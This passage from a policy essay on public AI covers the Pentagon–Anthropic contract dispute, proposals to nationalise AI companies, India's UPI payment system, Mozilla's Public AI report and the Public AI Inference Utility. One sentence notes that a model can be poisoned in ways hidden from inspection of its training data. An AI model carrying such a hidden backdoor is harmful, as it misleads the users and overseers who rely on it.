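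Nighohossian's other objection is more serious. Somebody has to choose which sources a model should rely on, and he expects the party in power to decide whether the *Wall Street Journal* counts for more than the *New York Times*. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure an administration can put on an AI company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026) dates the company's defence contract, worth up to $200 million, to July 2025. The Pentagon later insisted on terms that allowed any lawful use, while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to AEI, a conservative think tank, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel the contract, compel the company's cooperation or label it a supply-chain risk. The government then applied that label to an American company for the first time.

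Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, wrote that the label kept government agencies and their contractors and suppliers from doing business with Anthropic. They expected lawsuits over it.

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it was a private company. The managers of a federal AI agency would have answered to the same president as Hegseth. But the refusal gave only brief protection, since OpenAI took over the work within hours.

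Schneier and Sanders wrote their essay about the dispute in March, three months before Nighohossian's article, so they address his worry only indirectly. They conclude that people shouldn't count on a company's conscience. If the public finds a military use of AI unacceptable, they argue, new laws should restrict it, and other laws should protect suppliers from government pressure. They don't mention public AI in the essay, but the same kind of law could protect a public developer if Congress passed it and the administration obeyed it.

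Schneier and Sanders address the problem more directly in their 2025 book *Rewiring Democracy*. In an extract, *How to build AI for democracy*, they accept that a state might use public AI for the "oppression of its own citizens" and that readers may not trust their own government. They reply that "democracies give us more say in how they operate than corporations do", especially where markets lack competition. Their essay on the Pentagon weakens that reply, because it describes a competitive market in which users prefer one company's best model to another company's second- or even tenth-best only about six times in ten. Someone who dislikes a company's politics can switch to another today, but has to wait for an election to change the administration.

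The better defence is that anyone who distrusted the public model could still use a private one. A public developer could also keep its distance from ministers. Universities built Apertus, for example, and outsiders can examine its data, code and intermediate versions. But Schneier warns in *Trustworthy AI Means Public AI* (Schneier on Security, 2023) that someone can poison a model in ways that reading the training data wouldn't reveal. Keeping a developer away from ministers also distances it from voters. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list learning more about the Swiss public's preferences as future work. Apertus is Schneier and Sanders's leading example of public AI, but so far people can inspect it much more easily than they can vote on it.

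### The turn to nationalisation in 2026

The word "nationalized" in the Canadian essay's title is misleading. Schneier and Sanders meant that Canadian universities and public agencies should build a new model, not that the state should take over a company.

By June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a national wealth fund that would take half the stock of AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, along with seats on their boards. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) liked the senator's aims but preferred other means. They feared that a government with shares in AI companies would remove regulations and suppress competition to protect its investment. Norway's fund has large holdings in oil companies, and they thought this had made the Norwegian government slower to act on climate change. They wanted instead to raise money by taxing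 data centres' energy use and to gain influence through a public option, and said the idea was not to "seize" corporate AI. In July, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argued in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of public stakes in companies overlook the civic benefits.

In August, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the two companies may never make a lasting profit. Their models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, and free rivals are close behind. Schneier and Sanders proposed that if investors gave up on the companies, the government should turn them into public agencies. Research and product development would work like a national laboratory under Congress, while local or regional utilities would run the computers and charge regulated fees.

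This plan would convert two of the largest private providers into parts of the government rather than add a new provider to the market. That is nationalisation, even though other private labs could carry on. The plan partly avoids the authors' own objection to the senator's fund, because an agency has no share price to protect. But it strengthens Nighohossian's objection. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI accepted the work, they were at least separate companies making their own decisions, whereas under the August plan both would be government agencies.

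The plan also conflicts with its own premises. If free models are nearly as good as the companies' models, the government could build on those for far less money. Schneier and Sanders reply that the companies' talented staff and widely used products are worth saving. Yet they would also bring pay into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees leave, so the agencies could lose the people who made the companies worth rescuing.

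The proposal is Schneier and Sanders's own. The network's white paper calls for public providers alongside private ones. Schneier's involvement in the network doesn't make his later articles its policy.

By late October 2026, the condition for a takeover had not been met. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue and $8.9 billion in computing and infrastructure expenses in the first half of the year, though it also had other costs. The company had filed to sell shares but had not set a price range, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected OpenAI to follow in 2027.

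## Public purpose without state ownership: digital public infrastructure and Mozilla

For Schneier and Sanders, public control comes from elections and from agencies that answer to elected politicians. Researchers who study digital public infrastructure (DPI) instead ask which systems a society has to share so that many organisations can build on them. Those systems don't have to belong to the state. The Public AI Network drew on this research for its use of the word "public". Mozilla, a nonprofit with a long history of competing against large companies, came to a similar position at about the same time.

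### India's shared payment layer

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which opened in 2016, is probably the best-known example of DPI. Suppose a customer who uses Google Pay buys vegetables from a stallholder who uses a rival app, PhonePe. The customer scans a code and approves the amount with a PIN. Google Pay passes the request to UPI, which gets the customer's bank to release the money and the stallholder's bank to accept it. The payment takes seconds, and neither person needs to know which app or bank the other uses.

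The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, is a not-for-profit company owned by banks, some of them private. India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, supervises NPCI and runs some payment systems itself. Its *Monthly Payment System Indicators* list these separately from NPCI's systems, which include UPI. Private firms compete to supply the apps that people use.

UPI ought to help small firms, because people using a new UPI app can pay anyone on the system from its first day. A new messaging service, by contrast, is useless until your friends join it. The Public AI Network expects a similar benefit from public computing and data, which it thinks would "level the playing field" for start-ups and small businesses.

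Yet two apps handle most UPI payments. PhonePe had 45.1 percent by volume in October 2026 and Google Pay 31.9 percent, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026). Their combined share was 77 percent, down from 85.1 percent two years earlier. It had dropped below 80 percent for the first time in May, Outlook Business (2026) reported.

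In November 2020 NPCI announced that no app should handle more than 30 percent of payments. It gave the leaders until the end of 2022 to comply, then extended the deadline twice, most recently to 31 December 2026. Business Standard's sources expect another extension. An app above the limit would have to stop signing up new customers, but existing customers could still use it to make payments. At the pace of the past two years, Google Pay would fall below 30 percent in about eight months, but PhonePe would need more than eleven years.

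Part of the trouble may be that shops pay no fee on UPI payments. Small apps therefore have little income to spend on finding customers, while Google and PhonePe's backer Walmart can afford to wait. An unnamed person with knowledge of the matter told Business Standard that the decision about the deadline would have been easier if the fee had already been restored. The comparison with AI isn't exact here, since a company building on a public model could charge its own customers.

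PhonePe's chief executive, Sameer Nigam, says that his company's market share doesn't deter new entrants and that 600 million Indians have yet to join UPI. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is partly right. PhonePe's customers can switch to another app and still pay all the same people, so the company has limited power over them even with a 45 percent share. UPI seems to have done more to limit the leading apps' power over their customers than to reduce the apps' size.

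A public AI platform could turn out the same way, with small firms free to build on it but most users still choosing two or three products. A government that wanted a wider spread of providers would need a rule as well as a platform. India's experience suggests setting the rule early, before enforcing it would annoy the many people who depend on the leading products.

### What makes infrastructure public

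Some definitions of DPI list technical features, such as open standards, and others list essential functions, such as payments. UPI qualifies under both. In their March 2024 paper, Eaves, Mazzucato and Vasconcellos argue that neither kind of definition explains what makes such a system public. They think infrastructure is public when people design and govern it for the common good, which includes giving the public a say, opening access to everyone and sharing the rewards. A payment system could be open to every bank and still fall short if a few firms took most of the gains.

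The Public AI Network cites them in a footnote explaining that it uses "public" to unite a coalition around the common good. The Network gives states the leading role but leaves room for "public-spirited developers" and for people who rarely get to shape technology. It hopes the word can be "vague but exciting", the comment Tim Berners-Lee's manager wrote on his proposal for the World Wide Web.

The network's hope for vagueness is strange, because a few pages later it criticises terms such as "responsible AI" and "democratic AI" for being so open that companies can capture them. To prevent this, it requires Public AI to have universal access, public accountability and permanence. The network says it worked out this definition in its own public discussions, so the details appear to be its own, although the broad purpose has a source in research on digital public infrastructure.

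Its idea of infrastructure owes more to the legal scholar Brett Frischmann, whose book *Infrastructure* it also cites. His theory covers resources that many people can use at once, at least up to a point, and that are valuable mainly for what people do with them. A road, for example, carries deliveries, school buses and protest marches. Its owner can charge for the deliveries but can't charge everyone who benefits from children being educated, so an owner seeking profit will favour the uses it can charge for. Frischmann argues for keeping such resources open to all on equal terms, whoever owns them.

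The theory fits some parts of AI better than others. A million people can download the same model without leaving less of it for anyone else, but computing power is limited, and when a data centre is full, people have to wait or go without. Opening a model to everyone is therefore much cheaper than opening the machines that run it.

The network cites the Digital Public Goods Standard for the new public goods it proposes, such as a medical adviser. The Digital Public Goods Alliance maintains the standard, which allows a private company to own a qualifying project. The standard covers what a project releases and the project's purpose, but it doesn't require anyone to keep a service running.

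### Mozilla's parallel ecosystem

Nik Marda, Jasmine Sun and Mark Surman wrote Mozilla's *Public AI* report, published in September 2024. Marda worked on technology policy at the White House until late 2023. In Tech Brew's *Mozilla wants to start a conversation about who controls AI* (2024), he said the job had taught him to start with large social problems and then ask how AI could help, instead of promoting AI for its own sake.

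Mozilla's report calls for an "ecosystem" of projects with three aims. Public goods are open building blocks, such as data and models, that other projects can reuse. Public orientation means developing AI around people's needs and not only around what sells. Public use means applying AI to work in the public interest, especially work that companies neglect, such as detecting illegal mines, helping citizens deliberate and delivering medicine to patients' homes.

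Illegal mining is a convincing example, because people living downstream of a mine can rarely pay for software that finds it. Another example, in Mozilla's announcement of the report, is matching cancer patients to clinical trials. This is less convincing, because drug companies need trial patients and so have a commercial reason to pay for the matching.

The announcement gives everyday examples of public and private services existing side by side. Buses share the road with cars, the postal service competes with couriers, and viewers can switch between public and commercial television. Mozilla thinks each side pushes the other to be more trustworthy and inventive. This is close to the theory of public options, except that the public side can include nonprofits and companies as well as governments.

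Mozilla's last example is the choice between a commercial web browser and a nonprofit one, its own Firefox. Firefox shows that a public alternative can last for years without state backing. Mozilla's nonprofit status frees it from shareholders, but it has long depended on a competitor for most of its income. Google, which makes the dominant browser, pays to be Firefox's default search engine.

Funding is another difficulty. Mozilla wants the public side to become "a meaningful counterweight" to private AI, but it estimated that nonprofit laboratories had put nearly $1 billion into open-source AI, less than one percent of the hundreds of billions going into private AI. A project to find illegal mines might need far less than a frontier laboratory's budget, so the money would probably go further on neglected work like this than on trying to match the leading models.

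Beyond building technology, Mozilla's recommendations include public funding for open infrastructure and research, financial incentives for public AI, antitrust action, and protection for workers at every stage of AI production, according to Tech Brew. In its announcement, Mozilla also asked developers to make open models that could compete with private ones and the public to contribute data. It promised to expand Common Voice, its collection of recorded speech in many languages, and to keep giving grants to open-source projects.

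### Three aims and three features

The network requires each system to have all three features to count as Public AI. Mozilla's aims describe a whole ecosystem, so a project can count by supplying one useful piece. The Mozilla-backed tool llamafile, which helps people run models on their own computers, is plainly a public good in Mozilla's sense, but it would have difficulty meeting the network's test on its own because the public has no formal control over its development.

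Mozilla's public goods resemble the network's permanent public goods, but the network also requires lasting funds and protection against a later owner closing off what people have built. The network warns about start-ups that use venture capital to build apparent commons and later exploit them, whereas Mozilla has its own venture fund, Mozilla Ventures, and counts its investments as support for open-source AI. A start-up can do useful open work with that money, but its investors will eventually want a return.

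Public orientation is also a weaker requirement than public accountability. Developers can put people's needs first without giving anyone the power to overrule them, but the network insists that someone have that power. The network also wants essential services to be free or at cost for everyone, which none of Mozilla's three aims states directly.

The network's features do not guarantee public use. A public chatbot that is open to all and under firm public control could pass the network's test even if people mostly used it to write advertisements, which would contribute little to the work Mozilla worries about. The network asks builders to put public benefit first, but it also wants public versions of services that companies already sell.

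Despite these differences, Mozilla helps fund the Public AI Inference Utility, the network's sister project, alongside the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation. The Utility runs models that public institutions have built, and it exists because publishing a model turned out to be a poor way to give people access to it.

### Sweden's GPT-SW3 and the hosting problem

AI Sweden, the country's national AI centre, and its partners trained the GPT-SW3 family of models for Swedish and related languages. Magnus Sahlgren, who worked on GPT-SW3, spoke about it at one of the network's seminars. The white paper cites his talk for the complaint that hosting companies profit from models whose public builders still need outside funding. Without public computers to run the models for users, those builders can only provide access by releasing their models openly.

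In a hypothetical example, a university spends $20 million training a model and publishes it. A hosting company spends $1 on computing for every million tokens and charges $1.20. The university gets none of the 20-cent margin. Even if it got all of it, people would have to use 100 trillion tokens before the university recovered its $20 million. Other companies can host the same model, so the margin is likely to stay thin and users get most of the benefit.

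The builder's lack of steady income is therefore a bigger problem than the hosts' profits. Governments pay for plenty of research that companies later exploit, and they could fund models the same way. Another problem is that the builder may not see what people ask and where the answers fail, as the host does.

Sahlgren later joined Tan and colleagues in arguing that open-source AI needs public infrastructure. They point out that AI models, unlike ordinary software, need substantial resources before people can use them. Somebody has to supply the computing power and adapt, run and oversee the model, and few organisations can do all of this.

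### The Public AI Inference Utility

The Utility opened on 2 September 2025, the day the Swiss team released Apertus. People can use the Utility through a free chat page, and developers can connect their own programs to it. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) says that national supercomputing centres aren't set up to serve the public around the clock, and the Utility was meant to fill that gap. The gap may be narrowing, since Switzerland's centre, CSCS, now lists Apertus 1.5 among several open models it serves through its own system.

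Figures for the Utility's use are patchy. Public AI counted more than 15,000 users and 300 developers in the first week. Public AI's notes from a volunteers' call in November, *meeting 2025-11-10* (2025), list 1,534 active users, with a caution that the number wasn't very reliable. One volunteer said that most people she had talked to had never heard of Public AI. By June 2026 the service had thousands of users a day, according to *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*, by Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues, who work for Amazon's cloud business AWS, Intel and Public AI, so none of them is neutral. Even on their figures, the service is far too small to put pressure on OpenAI's prices.

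Most of the computing power has come from donors. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, name the Swiss centre, AWS, the cloud company Cudo, and national programmes in Australia, Germany and Singapore. *Behind the scenes* (2026), an account of the launch on Public AI's website, puts AWS's initial contribution at about $124,000 in credits over three months. The team used the credits for three clusters of eight processors in Zurich and planned for about 2,500 simultaneous users. At that rate, a full year would cost about half a million dollars. The whole service would cost more because other partners carried some of the traffic, but the credits lasted longer than expected.

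Half a million dollars is very little for a government that has already spent millions on training a model. The obstacle seems to be that no one is responsible for serving the public. Jourdan and colleagues say that research institutes publish a model and move on to the next project, and Imanol Schlag of the Apertus team told Sanders and Schneier that much of the work of maintaining a civic model doesn't help an academic get tenure.

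The Utility addresses the access half of the hosting problem by letting people without expensive hardware use Apertus or Singapore's SEA-LION for free. It hasn't addressed the funding half, since the model builders still receive no revenue from it and the host now depends on outside funding too.

Commercial hosts also stand to gain. Jourdan and colleagues explain that companies want to try a model before they commit to hosting it themselves on a service such as Amazon's. A free public service can therefore bring customers to AWS. That may be a fair exchange for $124,000 in credits, but the arrangement falls short of independence.

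Public AI hopes that governments and institutions will eventually provide stable funding. Meanwhile, it has been working on advertising and paid tiers. Subscriptions would fit easily with the network's idea of charging enough to cover costs. Advertising would be harder to reconcile with its public purpose, because it rewards a service for holding people's attention, which is the incentive Diane Coyle wanted a public competitor to avoid. The Swiss Public Inference Utility, a newer cooperative, might offer another route. A cooperative can give its members votes without a state owner, though it will also need income.

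### Must a public body own the system?

Two of the projects that Sanders and Schneier describe show that public ownership and openness don't always go together. SEA-LION belongs to a government programme in Singapore, whose developers trained the earliest versions from scratch. More recent versions mostly adapt open-weight models from Google and Alibaba, which don't disclose their training data, so Singapore's public sector doesn't know everything that went into the project it runs. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, publishes the data and code behind its OLMo models, so outsiders can inspect them thoroughly. But the public has no control over the institute, which relies on Google and Nvidia for computing power.

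Open release protects a model from political change in a way that public ownership can't, because a new government can close an agency but can't recall a model that people around the world have copied. Anyone can also inspect or adapt the model without government permission. But copying preserves only the existing model. It doesn't pay for processors or keep the model up to date, and it gives citizens no say in how the next version works.

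In a 2025 Bertelsmann Stiftung white paper, Sieker and colleagues treat publicness as a matter of degree, placing projects on six levels according to how open they are, what they are for and who controls them. Open tools from companies are at the bottom, and systems like Spain's ALIA, with public data, models and computers, are at the top. They favour new public institutions that coordinate many contributors over trying to build everything under public ownership. Their one firm condition is that governments should ensure at least one fully open-source model always exists close to the frontier.

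Sieker and colleagues use "fully open-source" to mean that a model's data and code are available as well as its trained parameters. Apertus meets that condition but is well behind the best models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is much closer to them, but Moonshot has released its weights without the training data. Sieker and colleagues also want public computing power for using open models as well as developing them, which would address the problem that GPT-SW3's makers ran into.

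The example of UPI suggests that the network needs an institution with a lasting duty to provide the service more than it needs state ownership. Banks own NPCI, but its job is to run UPI, and it has the authority to write rules for the apps, even if it keeps postponing one of those rules. The Inference Utility has an open-source interface and a clear public purpose, but it has no comparable mandate, and its donors can stop giving.
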